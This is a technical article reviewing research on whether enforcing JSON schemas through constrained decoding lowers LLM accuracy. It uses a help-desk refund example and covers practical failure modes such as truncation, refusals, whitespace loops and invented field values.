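A schema can change a model's answer as well as its format. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how often this makes answers worse. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing free text with enforced JSON, which differ in several ways at once.

Suppose the help desk also wants the model to work out refunds. A customer paid for three seats at $18 a month for two months but only ever used one, so the refund is $2 \times 18 \times 2 = 72$ dollars. Asking for this answer as a JSON record could lower accuracy in three ways:

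- Asking for the format changes the prompt, so the model may reason more briefly or along different lines.
- Enforcing the format blocks tokens, which can push the model into text it would rarely write.
- If the record has only an "amount" field, the model has no room to reason and must write the number without working through the sum.

A developer can measure how requesting JSON affects accuracy by comparing free-text answers with answers to a plain request for JSON. Turning on the mask with the same prompt then shows the effect of enforcement. To measure the effect of lost reasoning, the developer compares two schemas, one with a field for reasoning before the amount and one without.

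### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, compared free text with a request for a record containing a reason and an answer, and with JSON mode, which guarantees only valid JSON. They used nine versions of each prompt. The tasks included school arithmetic, joining the last letters of four names, and choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases. These are the average scores, in per cent, for three of the models:

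| Task | Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Arithmetic | Llama 3 8B | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |
| Last letters | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 |
| Last letters | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 |
| Diagnosis | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 41.6 | 60.3 | 84.9 |
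| Diagnosis | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.1 | 55.5 | 51.9 |
| Diagnosis | Llama 3 8B | 12.0 | 23.4 | 22.6 |

JSON mode did badly on the reasoning tasks, but both kinds of JSON beat free text on diagnosis, the task most like labelling tickets. At least one of the large losses in accuracy happened because the model answered before reasoning. On the last-letter task, every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" key before the "reason" key.

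Broken JSON explains some of the other losses. About 23% of Llama's JSON replies and 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's failed to parse on the arithmetic problems. On the last-letter task, though, only 0.15% of Llama's replies failed to parse, and its score still fell by 42 points.

Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* (November 2024), written for dottxt, a structured generation company. Kurt's main objection was that the prompts were not comparable. One JSON-mode prompt told Llama to use "the tool" but never mentioned JSON, the fields or what the tool was. A second model also extracted the answers from the free-text replies, which gave them an advantage. In one set of recorded replies, that model found the right answer 57% of the time, compared with 35% for a strict text pattern and 61% for a looser one.

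Kurt then reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with matching prompts. Enforcement raised the score from 77% to 78% on arithmetic, from 73% to 77% on last letters and from 41% to 44% on tracking shuffled objects. The last-letter gain is six of 150 questions. This is weak evidence that enforcement helps, but better evidence that it didn't do much harm.

The two sides had measured different things. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) points out that two of Kurt's three unconstrained prompts also asked for JSON, so on those tasks the rerun measured the effect of enforcing the format but not of asking for it. With the free-text prompts rewritten to leave out JSON, the article found no real loss in accuracy for Llama 3 8B on any of the three tasks.

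GPT-4o-mini gave a different result. Free text and enforced JSON scored about the same on arithmetic and last letters, but on shuffled objects enforced JSON lowered the score from 95.1% to 89.8% without worked examples, and from 92.7% to 65.9% with three. The mask was probably not the main cause, because with the same three examples, JSON written through function calling scored 69.5% and JSON mode scored 62.6%.

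### Most of the loss came from the prompt

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), who also compared enforcement with retrying, ran a larger study, *The Format Tax*, that separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial ones on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and on the reasoning tasks each had a place for reasoning before the answer. A right answer counted even if the format was broken.

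The open models averaged 61.5% on the three reasoning tasks in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Asking for the format lowered the score by about four points. Enforcing it lowered the score by less than two more, but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, asking for the format in the prompt had a significant effect even without a mask. Enforcing the format with a mask had a significant effect in 15, and in 3 of those it was the only significant effect.

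These counts understate small enforcement costs. If a share $d$ of $n$ questions changes between right and wrong when the mask goes on, and changes in both directions are about equally common, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{d/n}$$

With 500 questions, a quarter of which change between right and wrong, a difference in accuracy must be about 4.4 points to be significant. A real loss of two points would usually go undetected, so a non-significant result doesn't show that the mask didn't lower accuracy.

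The averages also hide one area where the mask did matter. On the mathematics problems in JSON, enforcement added several points to the loss for four of the six open models:

| Model | Free text | Change when asked for JSON | Change when JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.4% | −6.8 | −12.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.0% | −9.1 | −15.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 91.4% | −4.7 | −3.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 90.5% | −6.3 | −9.8 |
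| SmolLM3 3B | 67.4% | −11.9 | −22.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 71.7% | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Mathematical notation may be part of the reason, since its backslashes clash with JSON, but the comparison doesn't isolate that.

Asking for a structured format seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Structured replies were shorter than free-text ones 71% of the time, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. When a model answered a question correctly in free text, it answered incorrectly in a structured format about a quarter of the time, with or without the mask. This rate was lowest when the two replies had similar lengths and passed 40% when the lengths differed most. Some of these errors would have occurred without a change of format, because each question ran once at temperature 1 and two free-text runs would also sometimes disagree.

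The commercial models mostly avoided the loss. When a format was requested but not enforced, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points on average, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each, much of it on the logic puzzles. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2. Enforced JSON was nearly harmless for the three newer models. Enforced XML did more harm, and GPT-5.4 nano's mathematics score fell by 59 points. Instead of calculating, it often filled the answer field with a placeholder about how to proceed. Lee and colleagues think its training on structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars. Four small, cheap models are too few to show that commercial models in general have solved the problem.

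Asking for LaTeX also lowered five models' scores for writing quality, by 4.8 to 15.7 points out of 100, as judged by GPT-5.2. To check whether the judge just disliked the markup, the researchers removed it and had the text judged again. The scores barely changed, which suggests that the writing itself had got worse.

### Enforcement helps when broken JSON counts as wrong

Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favorable view of enforcement in October 2026. They changed only the mask, not the prompt or the expected format. As in their proof about masking, they counted as wrong any answer that the software couldn't read.

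On school arithmetic problems, when the JSON record included the model's reasoning, enforcing the format raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B from 42.1% to 71.8%, Qwen3-8B from 56.7% to 90.9%, and Gemma 2 9B from 0% to 86.7%. Gemma scored 0% without enforcement because only 0.2% of its replies could be parsed. Qwen3.5-9B, which already wrote valid JSON nearly every time, gained only 0.7 points.

Whether a schema mask appears to lower accuracy can depend on how strictly the same replies are scored. Suppose the help desk tests 100 refunds. Without the mask, the model gets 80 amounts right but wraps 30 of those 80 replies in a code fence. With the mask, it gets 75 right, all in valid JSON. The mask lowers the score from 80 to 75 under lenient scoring, which accepts fenced replies, but raises it from 50 to 75 under strict scoring, which rejects them.

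The same applies to the averages in *The Format Tax*. If validity and correctness were independent, about 32% of the unconstrained replies would be both valid and right, compared with about 51% with the mask. The lenient score is the better guide for software that removes code fences and repairs small faults.

A mask can also improve the content of an answer if the schema contains information about it. In the last-letter task, the answer always has four letters. When Llama 3 8B reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as JSON, enforcing only the JSON form left its score at 53.6%. Requiring exactly four letters as well raised it to 71.0%. In one reply, a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, but then wrote "oya". With the four-letter rule, it wrote "oyaa". The help desk could similarly require eight digits for order numbers, if they always have that many.

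Nguyen and colleagues tested the mask on plain classification by asking four small models to label film reviews as positive or negative. Scores with and without the mask were within 0.2 points of each other. When they kept the prompt but changed the mask to block both labels and allow only substitutes such as "good" and "disappointing", accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The help desk risks a similar loss if its prompt lists "billing" but its schema uses "payments".

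### An experiment with the opposite pattern

Verma tested three open models on 200 school arithmetic problems, with five seeds and the reasoning mode off. Asking for JSON did little harm and enforcing it did more:

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced | Cost of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% | 1.2 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% | 4.4 points |
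| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% | 25.3 points |

The result for gpt-oss-20b was noisy, and a difference of 1.2 points on 200 problems is too small to distinguish from chance. Llama's loss is far too large to be due to chance. Verma concludes that the effect of enforcement on accuracy depends on the model and that developers should measure it on the one they plan to use.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because Verma had left its reasoning mode on and the replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. If the error had gone unnoticed, JSON would have seemed to improve Qwen's accuracy enormously.

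### What differs between the studies

The three experiments differ in nearly every choice that could affect the result:

| | Lee and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Verma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Six open, four commercial | Ten open, plus one to extract answers | Three open |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics, science, logic puzzles, writing | School arithmetic, last letters, competition mathematics | School arithmetic |
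| Software for the mask | vLLM, or the provider's own service | Litelines, built on Outlines' core library | vLLM 0.23 |
| Schema | Reasoning, then answer, in four formats | Reasoning inside the JSON or before it | One JSON schema |
| Right answer in broken JSON | Counts as right | Counts as wrong | Unclear |
| Effect of enforcement | Small average loss | Usually a gain | Loss of 1 to 25 points |

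Scoring explains part of the gap between the first two studies, but not all of Verma's result. In Verma's study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.5% when asked for JSON, whereas Nguyen and colleagues got 42.1% from the slightly older Llama 3 8B under strict scoring. This suggests that Verma accepted imperfect JSON, which would remove the advantage that enforcement gets from strict scoring. Losing that advantage would not by itself produce a 25-point loss.

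The position of the reasoning could explain Llama's lower accuracy in Verma's test. Verma's chapter doesn't list the schema's fields, but if they left little room to work through the sum before the answer, the schema may have restricted Llama's reasoning as well as its format. A faulty engine or a clash between the prompt and the schema could also be responsible. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Finding out would require rerunning the Llama test with a second schema that puts reasoning first, and scoring the replies both ways.

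The prompt can matter more than any of these differences. Kurt and Nguyen et al. both tested Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task and enforced a JSON record with reasoning followed by an answer, but Kurt got 77% and Nguyen et al. got 2%. Kurt's prompt contained a worked example in exactly the required form, while Nguyen et al.'s had no examples and was worded differently. A worked example doesn't always help, though. On the same task, adding one lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 41.9% to 21.1%.

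### Room to reason before the answer

A schema that allows only a label or a number forces the model to answer at once. *CRANE* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) includes a proof that, according to Lee and colleagues, shows that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no tokens for reasoning, can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are roughly the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, however long the input. Reasoning tokens let the model store intermediate results and build on them.

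The simplest remedy is to add a reasoning field before the answer. The field should also be required, since Claude writes optional fields after required ones. In Tam and colleagues' data, enforcing a full schema rather than only valid JSON (JSON mode) raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 87.0% to 91.7% on arithmetic and from 76.0% to 86.1% on last letters. Free text scored 94.6% on arithmetic and 83.1% on last letters. Enforcing the schema also fixes the order of the fields, which may be why it did better than JSON mode.

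A reasoning field doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy, since the model still has to reason inside a JSON string. The alternative is to let it reason in ordinary text and apply the format afterwards, in one request or two.

With two requests, the help desk first asks the model to work out the refund in free text, then sends the reply back with an instruction to turn it into a record. It turns on the mask only for the second request. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, this did significantly better than one-step formatting in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worse in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 points. On the writing tasks it recovered part of the loss. For Qwen3-32B, the drop shrank from 6.8 points to 0.5. The second request takes more time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. It can also introduce copying errors, as Tam and colleagues occasionally saw with Llama 3 8B.

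The one-request version works by delaying the mask. *Thinking Before Constraining*, an earlier paper from the same group as Nguyen and colleagues, uses a method called InWriting:

1. The prompt asks for reasoning in ordinary text, followed by a small JSON record.
2. The model writes without a mask, up to a set limit, such as 600 tokens.
3. When the model picks the token that would end its reply, the decoder turns on the mask instead of stopping.
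4. The model writes the record under the mask, with its own reasoning still in view.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* follows the same principle with a free-text draft, which the model can consult while it writes the constrained output. InWriting added fewer than 15 tokens in the October tests. These are the scores for four of the models, all with enforcement and a restriction on the type of answer:

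| Task | Model | Reasoning inside JSON | InWriting | Two requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Llama 3 8B | 71.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Arithmetic | Gemma 2 9B | 86.7% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Arithmetic | Qwen3.5-9B | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| Last letters | Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Last letters | Gemma 2 9B | 43.8% | 56.6% | 54.1% |
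| Last letters | Qwen3-8B | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Last letters | Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |

On arithmetic, the three methods score within about two points of one another for the stronger models. Free reasoning helps most when a model reasons badly inside JSON, as Llama does on the last-letter task. Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON on that task, so free reasoning isn't always the best choice, though that model's scores also varied by several points between prompts.

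Many commercial models offer much the same thing through a reasoning mode, since the mask applies only to the final reply. Lee and colleagues tested this mode in the open models. With reasoning off, the average change on each task from asking for a format was between −11 and +3 points. With reasoning on for both formatted and free-text answers, it was between −3 and +8. Accuracy rose significantly in 43 of 72 comparisons, by 9.2 points on average, but fell significantly in 11, mostly on the logic puzzles. On the writing tasks, reasoning didn't close the gap and sometimes widened it.

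Tam and colleagues found that relaxing the format request also helped. When the arithmetic prompt asked for JSON without naming the fields, Claude 3 Haiku's score rose from 23.4% to 87.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 49.3% to 74.7%. But the help desk's software would then have to handle whatever keys the model produced, so this is of little use without a second formatting step. Lee and colleagues added the full schema, worked examples or both to the prompt, and most of the accuracy loss remained.

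### The wording of schema keys

Under a mask, the model writes each key before its value, so the key's name becomes part of the text the model continues. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* tests whether a more instructive name helps by replacing the neutral key "steps" with "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps". The long key appeared in the prompt's description of the schema, in the schema the mask enforced, in both, or in neither. All four versions ran on seven small open models with greedy decoding.

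| Model, on school arithmetic | Neutral key | Long key in the mask only | In the prompt only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

Changing only the enforced key helped five of the seven models and hurt the other two, both Llama models, which did best when the prompt and the mask used the same long key. This fits the film-review test, in which a mismatch between prompt and mask lowered accuracy, although Qwen2.5-7B did best with the mismatch.

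Putting the instruction in the prompt was safer. It raised the average arithmetic score of each of the seven models, though one model's gain could be chance. On harder mathematics problems, most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. One exception was the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which lost 17.8 points when only the enforced key changed. On arithmetic, the same change raised its score by 6.4 points under greedy decoding and lowered it by 13.4 at a temperature of 0.8.

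The experiment had no unconstrained condition, so it can't show whether enforcement lowered accuracy. It does show that two studies enforcing the same structure on the same model can get scores ten points apart because they name a field differently. Renaming a field, even for tidiness, is therefore a reason to rerun the accuracy tests.

### Constraints that block right answers

Everything above assumes that the mask allows the correct answer. This assumption often fails for program code, because token-by-token checkers rarely support the whole language. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) tested a decoder that enforces the type rules of TypeScript, where most compilation errors are type errors. The decoder didn't support some common features, such as calling a function before defining it.

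They ran six models ten times on each of 159 programming problems, at three temperatures. At a temperature of 0.1, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3% of the problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it. Every model scored higher without the constraint at every temperature, though two of the differences at temperature 1 were small enough to be due to chance. With the constraint, the weaker models wrote more programs that compiled but fewer that worked. Accuracy also fell in Li and colleagues' smaller test of a TypeScript checker, described earlier.

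One problem asked for a function that counts even and odd palindromes. The model began to call a helper function named "isPalindrome" before defining it. The checker therefore rejected the rest of the name after "is", and the model completed it as "isNaN", a built-in function that tests for something unrelated. The program compiled but gave wrong results. In other cases the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

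Biagiola and colleagues confirmed the cause in two ways. First, they trained models to write programs that the checker accepts, which raised Qwen's constrained score by 5.3 points and closed about half of the gap. Second, they tested TOML, a simple configuration format whose grammar a decoder can enforce completely. Enforcing the full grammar improved results by 2.5% for a model with 32 billion parameters and by up to 54% for one with 2 billion. Deliberately removing features from the constraint lowered performance by up to 97%.

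Record schemas can contain the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the help desk's "amount" field accepts only whole dollars, no valid record can hold a refund of $17.50, and if the reasoning field has a short length limit, the mask will cut the calculation short. To check for such faults, a developer can pass known correct answers through the engine and count how many it rejects, without running the model. Biagiola and colleagues collected 4,231 compiling programs that one model had generated without the constraint, which would have blocked 982 of them.

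## Failures that remain when the schema is enforced

Even when the help desk's schema allows every correct answer and the engine enforces it, some replies will be unusable. The service may cut a record off in the middle, the model may refuse, or stray text may end up in a field that accepts any string. Far more often, the record passes every check but some of its values are wrong.

### Truncated replies

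The mask blocks the end-of-reply token until the record is complete, but the service also stops the model at a token limit. AWS's *Get validated JSON results from models* warns that the reply is then incomplete JSON, even with structured outputs enabled. Anthropic marks these replies with the stop reason "max_tokens" and OpenAI uses "length", so software should check this value before parsing the reply.

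A retry needs a higher limit, because the same long record would run into the old one again.

Some programs repair truncated JSON by adding the missing brackets, which is risky for lists. If an invoice has 40 lines and the reply stops after 25, the repaired record is valid and looks complete. A developer can guard against this by putting a required field, such as the invoice total, after the list. A truncated record then lacks the total, and the validator rejects it.

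### Refusals

If Claude refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response still has the status code of a successful request, and Anthropic still charges for the tokens. Only the stop reason, "refusal", shows what happened. OpenAI puts the refusal in a separate field, and its content filter can also cut a record off partway through. Software that only checks whether the request succeeded will try to parse a refusal message as a record. At a help desk, messages that quote threats or abuse are the most likely triggers, and those should go to a person anyway.

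Putting a reasoning field before the answer often improves accuracy, but Anthropic warns that a field asking for Claude's thinking or step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal. It recommends asking for a short explanation instead and leaving the full reasoning to Claude's thinking mode.

### Rules that the service does not enforce

Open-source engines sometimes let through outputs that the schema forbids, and commercial services have similar gaps. Amazon's service, for example, accepts the "default" keyword, but it serves only as a hint to the model. If the help desk's schema gives "priority" a default of "normal", the model may write something else or, if the field is optional, leave it out, so the help desk's software has to fill in the default.

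Enforcement itself also fails sometimes. OpenAI's *Invalid Structured Outputs with gpt-4o and gpt-4o-2024-08-06 models* (2024) describes a fault lasting about two days in December 2024, when some customers received outputs that broke their schemas. In *Structured output not working via the OpenAI compatible layer*, a thread on Google's forum, developers reported that Gemini models had begun sometimes ignoring schemas in late October 2025. One output had a field named "story" where the schema required "answer". Google later replied that it had improved structured outputs and asked the developers to test again.

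In *Structured output*, a developer on OpenAI's forum showed a reply from GPT-5.4 that contained the same record twice, separated by a line break, with the normal finish reason. Each copy could be valid, but a parser that expects one record rejects the pair. The forum posts give no failure rates, so it is unclear how common these faults are. Validating every reply is still worthwhile because it takes almost no compute compared with running the model.

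### Endless whitespace

JSON allows any amount of whitespace between elements, so many engines allow a line break at most points in a record. This becomes a problem when the schema forbids what the model would otherwise write.

Suppose the help desk prompts the model for a priority, but the schema has only a "category" field. After the opening bracket, the model gives the key "priority" a probability of 0.99, a line break 0.002 and the key "category" 0.001. The mask blocks "priority", which leaves the line break with two thirds of the remaining probability. Greedy decoding picks the line break and, if the scores stay about the same, keeps picking line breaks until the token limit. Sampling would pick "category" after two line breaks on average, unless the repetition makes further line breaks more likely.

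Developers have reported failures that fit this explanation. In *Structured Outputs Infinite \n Newline Characters*, anon37473970 described GPT-4o records in which one object filled with line breaks until it reached the output limit. Most of the errors stopped after the team added a sentence to the prompt asking for the specified JSON structure. Another developer in the thread had described one schema in the prompt and enforced a different one, so the mask kept blocking a field that the model would otherwise have added.

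OpenAI's staff gave a similar account in *AMA on the 17th of December with OpenAI's API Team*. They said the loop occurs when a line break is the only valid token left, and that engineering changes cannot fix it. They probably meant that every other valid token had a negligible probability, because a record that allowed only line breaks could never finish. They advised simplifying the schema or making the prompt clearer.

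The whitespace can also come after a complete record. In *Structured output with responses API returns tons of \n\n\n\n*, a developer found that about one in ten GPT-4.1 replies ended with many line breaks, up to 100,000 characters. The mask should have allowed the model to stop by then, so a mismatch between prompt and schema doesn't explain this case.

Another developer in the same thread got 100,000 tokens of tabs after valid records from GPT-4.1 mini and stopped them with a frequency penalty of 0.2. This setting lowers a token's score by 0.2 for each time the token has already appeared, so after 50 tabs the tab token's score is 10 lower. The penalty also applies to the quotation marks and commas that a long record needs, so a large value could damage the record. GPT-5 mini does not accept the setting.

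A token limit slightly above the length of the longest normal record limits how long a loop can run. A developer on OpenAI's forum reported that asking for compact JSON helps only a little. On a private server, developers can build the grammar without optional whitespace, so the model cannot generate line breaks.

### Stray text inside string fields

A schema controls very little inside a free-text field, where almost any character is valid. In *Responses API + Structured Outputs (gpt-5.6-luna)*, a developer described a system that extracts food ingredients from Spanish messages and has a field for a question to the user. Every record was valid, but in some the field continued after the correct question with a Japanese word, Hebrew letters or what looked like the model's own reasoning, including the words "Need valid JSON only".

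The developer ran the request about 55 times. Around 7% of the replies, only about four, had severe faults, so the true rate could be from 2% to 18%. About half of the replies had milder faults in the same place, such as a trailing space. The same model, prompt and schema gave clean results through OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface. A later poster saw the problem with Chat Completions too, so the interface is probably not the whole cause.

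The developer suspects that the engine wrongly blocks tokens that cross the end of a string. Models often write a question mark and a closing quotation mark as a single token. If that token is blocked, the model has to write the question mark alone, and a separate quotation mark is then an unusual continuation. The model may choose another unlikely token instead, and each one makes the text after it stranger. This would explain why the faults always appear at the end of a string, but OpenAI had not confirmed it in the thread.

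Changes to the prompt, schema and reasoning settings did not help, so the developer added checks:

1. The software trims spaces and stray punctuation from the end of every string.
2. It searches the reply for scripts that the application never uses, such as Cyrillic or Japanese. Greek is exempt because "μg" is common in nutrition texts.
3. If it finds one, it discards the reply and sends the request once more through the older interface.

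This works only for applications with a limited set of languages. Another developer, who had seen similar faults with Gemini, moved long text out of the record into a separate request.

In *Gemini 2.5 Pro JSON responses contain only "string" or sections of prompt*, a developer reported that more than half of the calls suddenly returned valid records in which a field's value was the word "string" or a piece of the prompt, although the prompt had not changed for weeks. The model had apparently copied the name of the field's type from the schema. A validator accepts "string" because it has the right type, but a search for known placeholders would catch it.

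### Required fields with nothing to put in them

Without a mask, a model can omit a required value that the source lacks, and a validator will detect the omission. Enforcement prevents this, so if the refund record requires an order date and the customer never mentions one, the model has to make one up. OpenAI's guide warns that the model always tries to follow the schema and may invent values if the input is unrelated to it.

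Allowing null prevents invented values only if the model returns null when information is missing, so the prompt should tell it to do so. AWS's guide states that the model returns null for any field it cannot fill, but gives no figures for how reliably this happens. The help desk can measure this by deleting the order date from messages that contain one and counting how often the record still has a date.

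That test should count invented values separately from missing ones, as *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) does when scoring data taken from documents. It counts a hallucination when the model fills a field that should be null, and an omission when the model leaves out a value that the document contains. An omission leaves a visible gap that someone can fill, but an invented order date could decide whether a customer gets a refund.

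### A ticket that fits none of the labels

A closed list of labels has the same problem. For the customer's question about an office in Lisbon, suppose the model would answer "general question", "other" or "none" 90% of the time, with each answer again treated as one token:

| Answer | No constraint | Mask with three labels | Mask with "other" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "general question" | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
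| "other" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.71 |
| "none" | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| "account" | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| "billing" | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| "bug" | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The three-label mask raises the probability of "account" from 0.06 to 0.60. It gave "billing" 0.72 for the ticket about the frozen payment page, so the two tickets look about equally certain, although only one has a correct label. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 makes this worse, because the model then answers "account" 97% of the time and two runs agree 94% of the time. A developer who measures confidence by agreement would trust the label.

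The total probability of the allowed labels before masking still shows the doubt. It is 0.10 for the Lisbon question and 0.64 for the frozen payment page. If the service returns probabilities from before the mask, the help desk can send tickets with a low total to a person. The total is also low when the model gives much of its probability to a synonym for a valid label, so the software should first count known synonyms such as "payment" towards "billing".

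Adding "other" to the schema is simpler and works with any model. In the example it raises the probability of a sensible answer from zero to 0.71, because the model already gave that word some probability. If the model had put most of its probability on "general question" and very little on "other", "account" could still be the most likely label after masking. The prompt should therefore name the new label and explain when it applies.

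### Tool calls that should not happen

For tool calls, declining to answer means making no call. Verma tested this with the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard set of tool-use tasks. One part checks whether a call has the expected function and arguments, without running it. In the other part, none of the available tools fits the request, so the right response is to call nothing. Each part had 40 tasks and five seeds:

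| Model | Valid calls without enforcement | Valid calls with enforcement | Correct calls without enforcement | Correct calls with enforcement | Correctly made no call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 79.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 46.0% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement changed nothing for them. Enforcement made another 31 of Qwen's 200 calls valid, but the number of correct calls rose by only 11. Qwen had probably already chosen the newly correct calls correctly but formatted them badly. Verma did not publish the per-task results needed to confirm this.

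The models differed most in how often they made needless calls. Mistral and Llama were about equally good at writing calls, but Mistral called a tool on more than half of the tasks where none fitted. Verma gives only one rate of needless calls per model, so the test doesn't show whether enforcement itself makes them more common. A setting that requires the model to call some tool certainly would, because the model could no longer decline. A developer who needs that setting can add a tool that does nothing, which plays the same role as the "other" label.

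Measuring abstention also requires a parser that can read the model's calls. Verma excluded a fourth model that wrote its calls in its own format. The scoring software could not parse them and counted them as no call, which gave that model the best abstention score, 97.5%.

### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* compared validity with accuracy for 21 models. Each had to fill in a JSON record from a text, a scanned document or a meeting. The researchers converted the scans and recordings to text first, so the test did not depend on a model's ability to process images or audio. Averaged over the three sources, every model produced valid records more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. On the text tasks, GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.97% of the time but got only 48.6% of the records entirely right.

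One meeting transcript gave a product's target market as people aged 15 to 35. A model wrote "25 to 35", which has the right type and looks plausible. Only a comparison with the transcript would reveal the error.

These figures understate how useful the records are because a value counts only if it matches exactly. "United States" scores zero where the answer is "American", and a correct list in a different order loses points. With partial credit for overlapping words, GPT-5.4's score on text rises from 82.5% to 88.7%, which removes about a third of the apparent error.

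The main test only described the schema in the prompt. For three models, the researchers also enforced it, using the 115 meeting transcripts:

| Model | Valid records, schema in prompt | Valid records, schema enforced | Values right, schema in prompt | Values right, schema enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 95.6% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 77.3% | 86.9% | 19.0% | 21.2% |
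| GPT-5.4 | 86.9% | 80.8% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

An invalid record scores zero for all its values, so a change in validity also changes accuracy. Dividing accuracy by validity gives a rough accuracy within the valid records, which changed by less than one point for all three models. Enforcement made more of Gemini's records valid, but the values in its valid records were about as accurate as before.

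None of the three models reached 100% validity even with enforcement, and GPT-5.4 produced about seven fewer valid records with it than without it. The paper doesn't explain why. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, so truncation is a likely cause of some of the failures.

The best check for wrong values is to compare them with the source. Anthropic's citations feature links each statement to a passage in a document, but it does not work with structured outputs. A developer can instead add a schema field for a short quotation supporting each important value. Ordinary software can then search the source for it and flag the record if the quotation is missing. This would catch many invented values, though the model could still quote the right sentence and misread it.

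### What enforcement repairs in small models

Small models make more formatting errors, so they have the most to gain from enforcement. Chavan also ran the 14 tasks described earlier with two engines, Outlines and XGrammar. Both raised validity to 100% for every model. Accuracy rose too, as these scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, show:

| Model | No constraint | Outlines | XGrammar |
|---|---|---|---|
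| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.871 | 0.929 | 0.943 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.771 | 0.929 | 0.986 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.777 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 0.929 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

Enforcement worked best on the receipt task, where the two models that had written the prices as text went from a score of 0 to 1 once the mask allowed only numbers.

Another task required two tool calls, one to search the web and one to send an email. Qwen3 0.6B wrote only the search call, and enforcing the schema didn't change this because the schema accepted a list with one call. Raising the minimum to two would force a second call, but the model might repeat the search, and every request that needed only one call would get an unnecessary second one.

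Llama 3.2 1B wrote both calls under XGrammar and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The scoring checked only that the required fields were present, so the scores in the table are probably a little high. With 14 tasks, one failure changes a model's score by up to seven points, so the small differences between the two engines mean little.

### Schemas that are too large

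Enforcement can also fail before the model writes anything. *ExtractBench* contains 35 PDF documents, such as loan agreements, résumés and company financial reports, with schemas of 12 to 369 fields. Ferguson and colleagues tested six models from early 2026 or earlier, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt described the schema, 107 of 210 replies were valid, but only 77 were valid with each provider's enforcement switched on.

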